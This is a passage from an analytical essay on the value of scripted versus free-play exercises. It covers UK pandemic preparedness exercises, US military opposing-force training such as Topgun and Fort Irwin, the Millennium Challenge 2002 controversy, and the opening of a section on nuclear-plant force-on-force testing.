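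Hallett's evidence on the rest is much less favourable. The committee of ministers that discussed Cygnus in February 2017 never met again. It had set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but by August that year the official in charge of civil emergencies was warning that the health department had not given the programme enough resources. The target completion date slipped by a year. The board did not meet from November 2018 to November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020. Hancock said that when he took office he found the board's existence reassuring, since it seemed to show that "everything was in hand". His account suggests that an unfinished programme can be worse than none if a minister is reassured by it and stops asking about progress.

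The health department never assigned the actions from Alice to anyone. Its most senior official accepted that some had been only partly completed. Nobody wrote the briefing on South Korea or finished the planning for quarantine, and the department had paused related work on East Asian quarantine to reduce its workload. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to support people in isolation, did not learn of Alice until autumn 2022, through the Inquiry.

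Hallett concluded overall that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which "became an end in themselves". Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* adds that in 2021 the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, had reported the same failure to learn. Both bodies judged with hindsight, and neither can show how many lives would have been saved by completing the list of actions. Even following up Exercise Alice fully would have prepared laboratories for an outbreak of only hundreds of cases.

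### Starting in the seventh week

For a hazard without intentions, a script seems to find most of the gaps, and the more common failure is not acting on them. The table supports this fairly well. Each of the seven problems had come up in some form in at least one exercise, and from 2017 to 2019 people in Britain repeatedly failed to act on what exercises had found.

But the table counts every gap equally. For Britain, mass testing and lockdown mattered more than most of the others, and its exercises barely touched them. The cause was in the scripts. Cygnus began in week seven of the response, and Crimson Contagion began on day 47, also in the seventh week. Event 201's story required every country to lose control eventually. All three assumed that containment would fail, so their players could only manage the consequences. Hallett makes the same criticism of Cygnus, which gave participants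 no chance to stop or suppress transmission early on. South Korea and Taiwan had prepared to halt an outbreak, and in early 2020 they detected and isolated cases quickly.

The scripts were therefore better at exposing weaknesses in the plan than in the assumptions they shared with it. British planners expected influenza and did not think containment would work against it for long, so they wrote exercises about influenza after containment. An opposing team would not have solved this problem, because even a clever player acting as the virus in Cygnus would still have started in week seven. A second script that started on the first day with a different disease might have solved it, and the material for one was available. Hallett notes that no one in the health department or Public Health England put Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country would slow a new disease that was as unfamiliar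 as MERS and spread as widely as flu. In 2003, a Northern Irish exercise on SARS had already identified a need for more discussion of preventing the initial spread.

Covid-19 also involved many people with aims of their own, though the virus had none. Foreign governments outbid each other for masks, suppliers looked for a way into the priority lane, and people who spread rumours changed them as the news changed. Organisers can script a mask shortage, but a script is a poor way to find out what a buyer does when a rival offers double the price at the airport. Some free play, with teams acting as rival buyers or suppliers, would probably have taught more about those parts of a pandemic.

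### The Inquiry's remedy and Exercise Pegasus

Hallett's recommendations mostly concern follow-up to exercises. The central one, quoted in the UK government's January 2025 response, is that the four governments should together hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1* (2024) reproduces the deadlines, under which each government should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. Each government should put both documents in a single online archive open to everyone involved in emergency planning.

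The Inquiry also recommended regular use of red teams, by which it meant outsiders who "scrutinise and challenge" the principles, evidence and advice behind the government's plans, not a team playing an enemy. Given where the British exercises went wrong, outsiders like these are more useful for a pandemic. For example, an outsider reading the Cygnus script in 2016 could have asked why it started in week seven.

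Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first national test of whether Britain had learned from any of this. National Health Executive calls it the largest pandemic simulation Britain has held, with every government department taking part alongside the devolved governments and local forums. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) describes the design. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses are usually mild but can cause meningitis or paralysis. The exercise took place over three days, covering the disease's emergence on 18 September, its containment on 9 October and its mitigation on 30 October. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

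On paper, Pegasus fixed the two worst faults of Cygnus, since the disease was not influenza and the players started at the beginning of the outbreak. It is harder to tell what Pegasus found. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026 to replace the 2011 influenza strategy, draws on early findings from the exercise. According to National Health Executive, its measures include better services for mass testing and contact tracing and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals. These are sensible, but Covid-19 had already made the need for all of them clear, so they reveal little about what the exercise added.

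Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records a government whip telling the House of Lords that evaluation of the first three phases was still under way. The strategy promised the full report for winter 2026, so the councils and hospitals that took part would wait more than a year after the last day of play, in October 2025, for the complete findings. Counted from that day, the Inquiry's three-month limit ended in January 2026, though the government can argue that the exercise would not be complete until the recovery phase, then planned for the summer.

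## Opposing forces in military training: Topgun and the National Training Center

In 1967, North Vietnamese pilots watched how American pilots flew and changed their tactics to suit. The American losses that followed led the US Navy to create an opposing force, a permanent unit that plays the enemy in training. The US Army later built the National Training Center around one. Both forces imitate a particular enemy's equipment and style of fighting, but they choose their own moves and try to win.

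### The Navy's school for dogfights

Angevine's *Adapting to Disruption* (2020) reports that from 1965 to 1968 American forces shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiG fighters and lost 55 of their own aircraft, an exchange ratio of 2.1 to 1. The figure dismayed officers who remembered ratios several times higher in Korea. *Why America’s Air-to-Air Kill Ratio Dropped So Much During the Vietnam War* (2025) explains that the comparison was partly unfair, because the Korean figure covered only one type of fighter on combat patrols, while the Vietnam losses included transports, reconnaissance planes and rescue helicopters. But the trend was bad by any count. During 1967 the newer MiG-21s, guided by controllers on the ground, began to come in low behind the American formations, climb, and make one fast pass.

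In 1968 the head of the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why pilots were shooting down so few MiGs and how to triple their results. His team looked at everything from the factories to the cockpits. The *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969) put the chance of a kill at about one for every ten attempts to fire a missile. When experienced pilots flew mock fights over an instrumented range in California, they took about half of their simulated shots from positions where the missile could not have worked. The aircraft's computer could not calculate where a missile would work against a target turning hard at low altitude, so crews relied on "eyeball and intuition". Ault made dozens of recommendations, including changes to spare parts, testing and maintenance, a fighter weapons school at Miramar, near San Diego, and an instrumented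 range on each coast.

The school, soon known as Topgun, graduated its first class in April 1969. Veterans of the air war flew as the enemy in aircraft that, according to HistoryNet, differed from the Navy's own fighters and matched the abilities of likely opponents. After each fight, the instructors and students reconstructed it to find out who had gained the advantage and how, then flew it again. The students also learned to teach so they could pass the lessons on to their squadrons. More than 200 naval aviators had been through the course by mid-1972.

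The United States halted its bombing of North Vietnam from late 1968 to 1972, so the results fall into two periods, before and after the halt. The table uses Angevine's counts of MiGs shot down and American aircraft lost to MiGs.

| | Before | After (January 1972 to January 1973) |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 9 for 6, or 1.5 to 1 (October 1967 to October 1968) | 24 for 2, or 12 to 1 |
| Air Force | 27 for 24, or 1.1 to 1 (October 1967 to March 1968) | 48 for 24, or 2 to 1 |

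The Air Force is a rough comparison group for the Navy because its crews flew the same main fighter, the F-4 Phantom, against the same enemy in the same years, and their training had hardly changed. The Air Force had decided its problem was mostly technical and believed it couldn't spare the time or aircraft for a new course. Between the two periods, the Air Force improved by a factor of about 1.8 and the Navy by a factor of eight. If the Air Force's improvement reflects everything besides training that changed, a factor of about 4.5 in the Navy's improvement remains to be explained.

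Angevine thinks training was the key difference, and aircrews mostly agreed. Air Force Phantom crews interviewed after the war gave the Navy's training programme as the first reason for its better ratio. Navy fliers back from a second tour said that meeting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good."

### How much of the 12 to 1 belongs to Topgun?

The Navy's famous ratio is based on only two losses, and two more would have halved it. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between the services. If they had been equally good and each fight independent, the Navy would have come out this far ahead by chance about one time in a hundred. But the fights were not independent. William Sayers, a retired military analyst writing for HistoryNet in 2018, points out that Navy crews, including several Topgun graduates, shot down eight MiGs without loss on 10 May 1972. By his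 count, they shot down 11 more for three losses in the rest of the war, a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

The two services also fought in different conditions. Most Air Force strikes came overland from Thailand, so enemy radar detected them early and MiGs had time to get behind them, often where the Americans had no radar cover. Navy aircraft came in from the sea, with ships behind them to warn them of enemy aircraft. Sayers reports that aircraft already fighting on the defensive made up 65% of Air Force losses but only 20% of Navy and Marine losses. Seven of the eight MiGs on 10 May were older MiG-17s, which North Vietnam then largely withdrew from combat. The Air Force faced most of the MiG-21s.

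The two services' missiles also differed. The Navy's latest version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force's newest version scored four in 31. The Air Force used the unreliable radar-guided Sparrow for 30 of its 48 kills. Topgun accounts for some of this difference, because its instructors told students to avoid the Sparrow, but training could not have made the Air Force's Sidewinder work. The Air Force also sent its crews home after a year or 100 missions, whereas Navy crews came back for several cruises. By June 1968, Air Force fighter pilots over North Vietnam had an average of 240 hours in their type of aircraft, down from more than 500.

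Sayers's best evidence comes from the last months of the war. In August 1972 the Air Force opened Teaball, a centre in Thailand that combined radar with intercepted enemy radio traffic and warned pilots where the MiGs were. The fighters it sent to hunt MiGs then shot down 15 for one loss, without Topgun training. This sample is also small, and one more loss would have cut the ratio to 7.5 to 1, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that training explains nearly everything. The crews of four-fifths of the American aircraft lost in combat had noticed the attack too late or not at all, and dogfighting practice does little to help a pilot who never sees the other aircraft.

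Topgun probably made the Navy's crews a good deal better, though 12 to 1 overstates its effect. The figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the thinking opponent and how much from the rest of the course, which included unfamiliar aircraft, a lot of missile practice and unusually good teachers.

The Air Force was persuaded to form its own "aggressor" squadron in October 1972. In 1975 it began Red Flag, a series of large mock air battles meant to give pilots the equivalent of their first ten combat missions, when most losses occurred. *What Are We Afraid Of?* (Cancian, 2002) cites Air Force research that found pilots had a 60% chance of surviving their first engagement and a 90% chance by their tenth mission. Some of that rise must come from selection, because the weakest pilots were the most likely to be shot down early and so were missing from the later figure. Peacetime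 practice can reproduce only the part of the rise that comes from experience.

### The resident enemy at Fort Irwin

The Army opened its National Training Center in the California desert at Fort Irwin in 1981. An armoured cavalry regiment is based there and plays the enemy, with its own uniforms and distinctive vehicles. Brigades of several thousand soldiers come for a few weeks to fight it. In 2002, Cancian, then a colonel in the Marine reserve, counted nine visits a year.

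Every weapon that fires in a straight line carries a laser, and soldiers and vehicles are fitted with sensors that register hits. This settles most arguments about who shot whom, and computers record the battle for replay. Lasers cannot simulate falling shells, so observer-controllers, experienced soldiers who travel with the visiting unit, decide what damage such fire does. They also enforce the safety rules and lead the after-action reviews, in which the participants, including junior soldiers, have to work out what happened and why. According to one typical summary quoted by Cancian, the visitors put too little strength into their main attack, failed in their mission and lost two-thirds of their combat power.

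Visiting brigades usually lose because the resident regiment knows the terrain thoroughly and has practised a few simple tactics until it does them very well. The regiment also fights the same kind of battle against one brigade after another, while each visitor has to learn the terrain from scratch. A defeat at Fort Irwin is therefore weak evidence that a brigade would lose a war, since few real enemies would have had so much practice. Cancian says the Army resisted pressure to make the regiment easier to beat and treated the battles as training rather than a test, so that commanders could admit mistakes. If defeat ended careers, visiting commanders would have reason to ask for a weaker enemy.

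He also reports that Army officers became much more eager to read the lessons of earlier rotations, because those lessons now affected how well they would perform. The Army copied the model for its light infantry and its forces in Europe. It also built a computer version for senior staffs that did not need thousands of soldiers in the field, and the opposing force regularly won there too.

It is harder to show that this training helped in war. Many Army officers, Cancian writes, saw the 1991 Gulf War as proof, because American units were better than the Iraqis in tactics as well as technology. The U.S. Army's *Rethinking Large-Scale Combat Operations Training* likewise credits that war with demonstrating the centre's effectiveness. But the United States also had better tanks and command of the air, and the Gulf War offers no comparison as close as the one between two services flying the same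 aircraft. The closest is with the Marine Corps, which had much less training of this kind, by Cancian's account, but also defeated the Iraqis in front of it within days. The Marines' success makes the quick victory poor evidence for the centre's effectiveness, though it doesn't prove the centre was useless, since they faced different troops on different ground.

### The case for free play as a general rule

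Much of the argument for using opponents like these everywhere has come from Marine officers. Cancian complained in 2002 that the typical Marine exercise was heavily scripted, with an enemy who was told when to resist and when to fall back. In his view, Marines were practising techniques and procedures but not tactics, though they told themselves they were practising all three. A unit can learn from a script how to bring down artillery fire on time, but not whether the attack was a good idea, because every attack succeeds in an unopposed exercise.

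Cancian's best examples are plans that failed once an opponent was free to resist them. In 1982 the Marines' Amphibious Warfare School made its final exercise free play, and the opposing force crushed the "Marine" side three times. In a later series of experiments, the Corps found that its methods for fighting in cities, borrowed from civilian police, led to unacceptable casualties. To check whether an exercise is really free play, Cancian proposed asking whether the home side ever loses. This check is useful but not sufficient, because a script can also make the players do badly, as it did in Dark Winter.

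In *Free Play Training*, Marine captains Brusch and Hotvet (2012) write that much so-called free play is free on only one side. The unit in training makes its own decisions, while a coordinator who knows its plans directs the enemy. Their alternative is "The War", the final exercise for new lieutenants at the Marines' Basic School. Each student company splits in two, and the halves fight each other for seven days across most of the training areas at Quantico, Virginia. The staff set broad, opposing tasks and assign new ones when a side wins decisively or can't go on. The only debrief comes at the end, when both sides review the main decisions together and each learns what its opponent knew and intended at the time, which would be impossible if the enemy had only followed a script.

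The Army's most detailed recent account is Chang (2022), *Train to Outthink, Outmaneuver, and Outfight the Enemy*, which describes Rifle Focus, an exercise a National Guard battalion held in Poland in 2021. Three companies, each reinforced to about 200 soldiers and 40 vehicles, took turns over 15 days, with two fighting while the third supplied the observers. The exercise didn't use lasers, because thick woods would have blocked them and they take a lot of support to run. Instead, the observers used written rules to decide casualties. A dead rifleman was worth one point, a company commander 25 and a fuel truck 55, so going after whatever would cripple the other side earned more points than killing large numbers of soldiers. When one company captured the other's radio plan, the director let it listen in for several hours.

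Chang reports that companies learned to scout on foot and ambush vehicles, and that one cut the time it needed to assemble and leave its base from almost four hours to 52 minutes in two days. The winning commander called the exercise the most effective training he had ever had. These accounts come from people who organised or took part in the exercise, and no similar battalion trained in the ordinary way for comparison. The most impressive result, the faster departure, is also something a unit can practise against a stopwatch without an enemy, although rivalry evidently made these soldiers want to do it faster.

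### Drills, safety and certificates

Nobody in this debate wants to abolish drills. Brusch and Hotvet call the basic ones irreplaceable and say it is misguided to expect free play to teach them. A soldier under fire has no time to invent a way of treating a casualty. The U.S. Army's *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) extends the argument to whole battalions, recommending that they rehearse a playbook of standard attacks and defences for when there is no time for full planning, and adapt the chosen play to the situation. StrategyPage's *U.S. Navy Runs From Reality* (2008), an unsigned commentary that favours free play, reports a stronger claim by some naval officers, that commanders who know their procedures thoroughly will adapt quickly enough anyway. The Navy's experience in Vietnam counts against that claim, at least for pilots.

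Safety sets a firmer limit, because two forces can't fire live ammunition at each other. Soldiers who need to practise with real shells must do it on a range, with known targets and agreed directions of fire. Free manoeuvre is risky even without ammunition, and Angevine grants that the more realistic training at Topgun and Red Flag was also more dangerous. The Air Force had cut its annual aircraft losses from 824 in 1951 to 262 by 1965 and didn't want them to rise again. Angevine blames the resulting limits on manoeuvre for much of the unrealistic training its crews received before Vietnam. Commanders see a training accident at once but may not see that a pilot is unprepared for combat until years later, so their caution is easy to understand even where it leads to more deaths in the end.

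Free play also poses a problem in large exercises, because armies use them to certify that units can carry out a list of set tasks. If the opponent is free to choose its moves, a battalion may never have to defend a river crossing, and one that blunders in the first hour may spend the rest of a rare and expensive day out of action. Cancian accepted scripting for the Marines' biggest staff exercises, which involved hundreds of people and had to unfold as planned to cover every objective. He suggested a separate, smaller free-play exercise for commanders and their key staff.

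Canada's main army exercise, Maple Resolve, shows what can happen when one exercise is used both for free play and to certify units in set tasks. It is meant to be force-on-force, but *Surviving Contact* (Boisvert-Novak, 2018) reports that it "remains largely scripted". The enemy can often choose its tactics, but only within fixed phases of attack, defence and stability operations. Boisvert-Novak helped to plan one battalion's part in the 2018 exercise. The battalion was ordered to destroy a position guarding some crossing points. Its staff wanted to pin the defenders down while the rest of the brigade crossed further north and cut them off. The organisers made the battalion attack head-on instead. It took significant casualties and slowed the whole brigade, and the controllers admitted afterwards that they had needed to certify it in that task. The certification requirement thus kept the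 staff from using a better plan, although free play is meant to encourage staffs to find one.

Hillier (2019), in *Analytical Wargaming*, blames scripting on shortages of time and money and an aversion to failure. He thinks scripts hide units' real strengths and weaknesses, which makes the lessons the army collects afterwards less useful.

Organisers can fairly easily avoid losing a training day by letting a mistake count and then restarting the fight. In a Canadian computer exercise in 2018, they restored a unit from 25% of its strength to 90% so that the brigade could carry on. Boisvert-Novak objects to this, but the rest of the brigade did need something to do. Rifle Focus handled the problem better. Its "dead" soldiers waited four hours before they returned, long enough for their side to feel the loss, and each rotation contained more than one battle. When the two sides circled each other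 in the woods without meeting, the director sometimes gave them better intelligence or a deadline for attacking. The organisers therefore controlled the pace but left the fighting to the companies. These methods are less help with certification, and armies probably need to test set tasks in a separate exercise.

In 2025 the US Army merged the command that develops its future forces with the one responsible for training and doctrine. Small Wars Journal (2025) presents the new Transformation and Training Command as a way to get new technology and methods into units' training faster, as drones and sensors change the battlefield. The merger doesn't by itself make exercises less scripted. In the Army's field exercises, the opposing force still surprised commanders. In From the Green Notebook's *Saber Junction 25*, the commander of a visiting regiment describes waking to find that the enemy had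 broken through the lines and reached the rear area. The staff had a chart showing which decisions to make and when, but they had missed the signs that one was due.

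## Millennium Challenge 2002: free play promised and withdrawn

The US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for getting the services to fight together, ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge 2002 from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people, some using real aircraft and ships and others at computers running 42 linked simulations. The command had promised free play. The red team sank much of the blue fleet on the fourth day, and by the end of the first week the organisers were giving the red team its orders.

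The main source for how this happened is *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a report by the red team's commander, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. It lists the limits on his side and the reasons the organisers gave for them. Van Riper was hardly neutral, since he had doubted the ideas under test from the beginning. But he dated the report 12 August, when events were fresh, and quoted the control cell's messages with the times they were sent. The report stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it. The National Security Archive (2024) says the release took eleven years and review by five agencies.

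### A theory that needed an enemy

Garamone (2002), in *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a Defense Department news story published a week before the start, explained that the purpose was to find out whether a theory of war worked before relying on it in combat. The theory was called "rapid decisive operations", and it depended on several newer ideas. A permanent headquarters team would be ready before a crisis began. An "operational net assessment" would combine everything known about an enemy's politics, economy and forces, so that the staff could predict how the enemy would react. In "effects-based operations", commanders would then choose whatever military, diplomatic or financial action most weakened the enemy's will and ability to resist. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, states the hypothesis in *Millennium Challenge 2002*: if a headquarters had these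 tools, it would be able to win quickly against a "determined" enemy in 2007. A fair test therefore required an opposing force that was free to fight with determination.

Zenko (2015) gives the fullest independent account in *Millennium Challenge*. B. B. Bell, an Army lieutenant general, led the blue team of 350 people. Van Riper led the red team of 90 and played a rogue general in a Gulf country resembling Iraq or Iran. The rogue general had chemical weapons and ties to terrorist groups, and his forces held disputed islands. Gary Luck, a retired Army general, led the control cell.

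Van Riper had played the enemy for the same command a year earlier. In that exercise the control cell told him that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried ballistic missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise supported its ideas. When Van Riper objected, he received a promise that the next one would be honest free play. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, repeated the promise in public on the eve of Millennium Challenge: "this is free play. The OPFOR has the ability to win here." (OPFOR is short for opposing force.)

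### The strike on the fleet

By Van Riper's account, blue began by giving his character until the morning of 27 July to meet eight demands. According to Zenko, the last was surrender. Van Riper tried twice to open talks but failed. On 26 July he rehearsed an attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, keeping them over land, and blue did not react. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of striking threats first, so he expected an invasion and decided to strike before it came. Early on 27 July a second group of American amphibious ships, which carry landing forces, came through the straits, and he attacked.

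Van Riper had prepared for an enemy who could intercept almost any electronic message. Couriers carried his most sensitive orders, and control towers used flashing lights instead of radio to clear aircraft for take-off. Missiles came from land launchers, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. The fleet's defences could not track so many targets at once. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

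Accounts differ on how many ships blue lost. Zenko counts 19 sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, a 2024 Washington Post article by Jones, the journalist who got Van Riper's report released, also gives 19. The Tenth Man Podcast repeats another common tally of 16 ships (one carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships). Censors blacked out the total in Van Riper's report, but the legible text says that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the losses, and that they included four amphibious ships. The control cell ruled that blue had lost four ships, none of them an amphibious ship or a major warship, which means it restored 15 if the count of 19 is right.

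Van Riper writes that the cell reached its figure by working backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for blue to carry on. Anderson, who was on the red team, and Dilegge report in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the organisers restored the fleet several times and took capabilities away from red each time, until blue could hold its own. Van Riper describes only one restoration, but he adds that the official losses differed from the computed ones throughout the exercise, including for air and land forces.

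### How the organisers limited the red team

The refloating became famous, but some limits on the red team were in place before the strike and others came after it. The table lists the main ones, all from Van Riper's report.

| What the red team could not do | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ships on their way to the Gulf | The 17 days before play began | Blue could not revise its orders during that time |
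| Start a significant attack between 21:00 and 09:00 | Throughout, under rules rewritten on 28 and 29 July | Too few blue support staff and simulation operators |
| Launch ballistic missiles outside set hours, or without advance notice | From the start | The simulations were tied to real-world systems |
| Press its effort to hide whether the general was obeying his government | First two days | Too few civilian officials on the blue side |
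| Shoot down a civilian aircraft carrying out military transport | 27 July | The computer handling blue's deployment had little memory to spare |
| Use chemical weapons | From 29 July | Out of character; later, secrecy rules |
| Defend two of the four disputed islands | 5 August | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| Keep its general hidden | 5 to 9 August | Blue's sensors could not find him |

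Most of these reasons are practical, and some are good. An exercise that runs day and night needs two shifts of operators. Zenko describes the night rule as a truce that bound both sides, but the wording Van Riper quotes from 29 July restricts only Red: "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may." A shortage of operators can't explain a one-sided rule, because a Blue attack at night needs operators too.

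Other limits strengthened blue. The red team had to document every weapon it wanted and show that it could plausibly have it by 2007. Blue had an airborne laser and a class of destroyer that did not yet exist, as well as missile interceptors that were not due until 2008, when the first 50 would arrive. Van Riper lists 68 and 49 firings in a partly censored passage, and calculates that blue fired 67 more missiles than would have been available even if those 50 had come a year early. Giving one side future weapons is a reasonable way to see what they would change, but giving it more of them than anyone planned to build is less reasonable. Van Riper warned that blue's success at missile defence proved nothing.

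On 29 July the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to his chief of staff. The stated reason was that blue had not yet "set conditions" for its landings by air and sea, so the red forces had to be rearranged. Red's air-defence crews were ordered that day to turn on their radars and absorb the strikes that would follow. If enough of them survived, the controllers would switch them off in the simulation. The reason given for the hurry in one message was that blue was "up against a real world event". According to Zenko, the control cell also forbade red to fire on the transport aircraft bringing in the troops. Van Riper told his staff to obey, gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

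The scripting also affected evidence about the ideas under test. Early in the exercise, blue planned a raid on a terrorist group, and Bell cited it at a review on 1 August as a sign that the net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information had come directly from special-operations staff in the control cell, who linked the raid to the net assessment's database only afterwards. On 5 August blue bombed a store of chemical warheads. The control cell ruled that the bombs had destroyed the target completely and caused no casualties, so the strike counted as a success in the exercise. Kernan later admitted to reporters that what seems to be the same strike was a mistake with "horrific effects" on civilians.

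### The organisers' defence

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said that Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, when it was first of all an experiment with a long list of ideas to try. Congress had required both live troops and simulation, and the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them for real operations after the attacks of 11 September. If red had put long-lasting chemicals on the landing area in a real war, American commanders would have waited or gone elsewhere. They could do neither on a training range with the aircraft due back, so the command did not let Van Riper use the chemicals at that point ("we basically said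 he can't do it right now").

He also argued that faults in the simulation made the first strike look worse than it should have. The live ships had to keep to approved lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. Ships that would normally have stayed beyond the horizon were suddenly visible from the shore, and "that's about the time he attacked". The organisers had also turned off the simulated ships' self-defence systems, which had been firing at airliners and merchant ships.

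Van Riper's report contains a partial check on this argument. After the organisers found that blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles, the naval expert removed every hit by those missiles and counted again. The total fell by one ship, the cruiser Antietam. The recount did not correct for the fleet's position, which must have helped the speedboats and the shore launchers, so 19 is not a reliable forecast of how many ships such an attack would sink in a real fleet.

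The faults in the simulated ships don't explain why the blue staff failed to see the attack coming, so the strike was still a fair test of the net assessment, which was supposed to warn them. Cash said that "obviously, it failed". He could see both sides' plans and had watched the staff miss the signs, although Bell had sensed the danger from talking to other commanders. Blue also had a written warning. Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary dated 15 July, 12 days before the strike, in which blue judged that red aircraft were training for near-simultaneous missile strikes on a major American ship.

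Some of the ideas did not need a free opponent. Kernan's favourite result was a communications system, built for about $500,000, that let the commander run the landings while travelling by aircraft and ship, with only about 15 minutes out of contact. He defended a later raid, which the organisers had forced on blue, by saying that they wanted to see how quickly the headquarters could plan it and cared less about whether it succeeded. A scripted exercise can test such things, but it cannot show that blue would win quickly against a determined enemy, which was the hypothesis.

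Senior officers denied any rigging. General Peter Pace, the second-highest officer in the armed forces, said that "the money was well spent", as reported in Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002). In its 752-page final report, which the public did not see for about ten years, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the event a "major milestone" and its most realistic assessment of the concepts to date. Yet in a passage of the same report that Zenko found, the command conceded that the organisers had constrained red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this had ensured a blue victory. Van Riper had made nearly the same complaint in a leaked e-mail, quoted by Slate, saying that a two-sided game "simply became a scripted exercise", so the remaining disagreement was mainly about whether the scripting mattered.

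### Why the promise failed

Kernan may well have meant his promise of free play. He had chosen Van Riper himself, knowing him to be devious and controversial, which would be an odd choice if he wanted an obedient opponent. But the way the command had set up the exercise made the promise very hard to keep.

One problem was that the command was testing its own work. Cash told reporters that his directorate had developed the concepts and designed the experiment. Anderson and Dilegge write that the concept staff also oversaw the red, blue and control cells and ran the analysis, so that they could overrule any result that embarrassed them. They say the command had already got rid of independent analysts who recommended dropping the concepts after smaller trials. The analysis plan, as Van Riper quotes it, defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive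 operations, a definition that left out rejection. Even so, Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready, and that effects-based operations and the net assessment needed more work. He still expected effects-based operations to become the way the country fought.

The timetable was a more immediate problem. The 36 hours with the transport aircraft made up less than 7% of the 23-day exercise, but much of the rest had to fit around them. The red team sank the fleet on the fourth day, and according to Van Riper's report, blue's transport aircraft flew on the night of the seventh. Blue could not land troops from the sea without a fleet, and real troops were waiting in North Carolina and California. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan told Zenko. Because a free opponent may win at any time, an exercise cannot allow free play up to a given night if its schedule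 requires blue to be undefeated that night.

The timetable also gave red an advantage that no real enemy would have had. Kernan complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". A real American commander could have delayed or moved the landing, but Bell could do neither. Some restraint on red was therefore fair, although the fixed schedule had created the weakness that the organisers used to justify it. It would have been simpler to let the troops practise their landing as a drill while the simulated war went on without them. Kernan came close to this in September, when he said he would prefer to try such concepts in simulation, where the organisers can stop, reset and rerun an event. The transport flights also explain less of the later scripting, because the scripted surrender of the islands came on 5 August and the scripted death of the red general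 on 9 August, well after the transports had flown.

The control cell also had no firm duty to record why it overruled the red team. There were three different explanations, for example, for the refusal to let the team use chemical weapons. On 29 July the exercise director told Van Riper that nerve gas did not fit the character he was playing. On 1 August the explanation was that blue's response would involve secrets too sensitive for the exercise's security classification. In September Kernan told reporters that the reason was the 36-hour limit on the aircraft. All three might have been true, and any one might have been sufficient, but without a ruling written at the time nobody can tell which one decided the matter. The argument about character is the weakest. Cash repeated it at the briefing, saying that the organisers had worked hard on the general's persona. Van Riper replies in his report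 that the persona came from Cash's directorate and clearly included the use of chemical weapons if blue invaded the mainland.

Zenko told Jones that an organiser with so much else to run would naturally refloat the ships, and doing so was not in itself dishonest. The organisers could have kept the first result as a finding and begun a second run under stated conditions. According to Anderson and Dilegge, the control cell promised the red team that the analysis would include the earlier runs, but the analysis left them out. Cash insisted that his staff had documented everything. The command's final report mentioned the surprise attack, but Jones found that it rated the loss of an entire carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

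The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) compares the affair to Japan's war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which several Japanese carriers were sunk and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle. The real battle went much as the game had. The Americans had a better excuse, since thousands of troops were waiting for their turn, but in both cases the officers who most needed to believe the result had power over the umpires.

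Van Riper's evidence also has limits, because he could see what the organisers did to red much better than what blue was trying to do. He concluded that blue had made almost no use of propaganda or diplomacy, but the control staff told him afterwards that blue had run many information operations, which for some reason never reached his team.

Bell was in a better position to judge what blue had learned. He told Zenko that the red team had "sunk my damn navy", and called it "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson". His team used the lesson to beat off red's later attacks, although by then red was fighting under heavier restrictions. He thought Van Riper had done exactly what an opponent should by attacking in a way the command was totally unprepared for. Bell became a four-star general soon afterwards and joked that his superiors must have decided the beating had taught him something.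 He set up at least 20 red teams, by his own estimate, in his later commands in Europe and Korea.

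## Mock attacks on American nuclear power plants

Since 1991, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, has used force-on-force exercises to find out whether the plants' private guards could stop an armed attack. In these exercises, two live forces fight each other with simulated weapons. The NRC judges the plants from outside, whereas in Millennium Challenge the command that had developed the ideas also ran the test and judged the result. The NRC publishes yearly totals but keeps the details secret. In April 2026 it decided that the plants should run these exercises themselves after 2028.

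### Planning the assault

The attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy a "target set", the smallest group of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the stored spent fuel. They must disable the whole set, so the guards can protect the plant by saving any one part of it.

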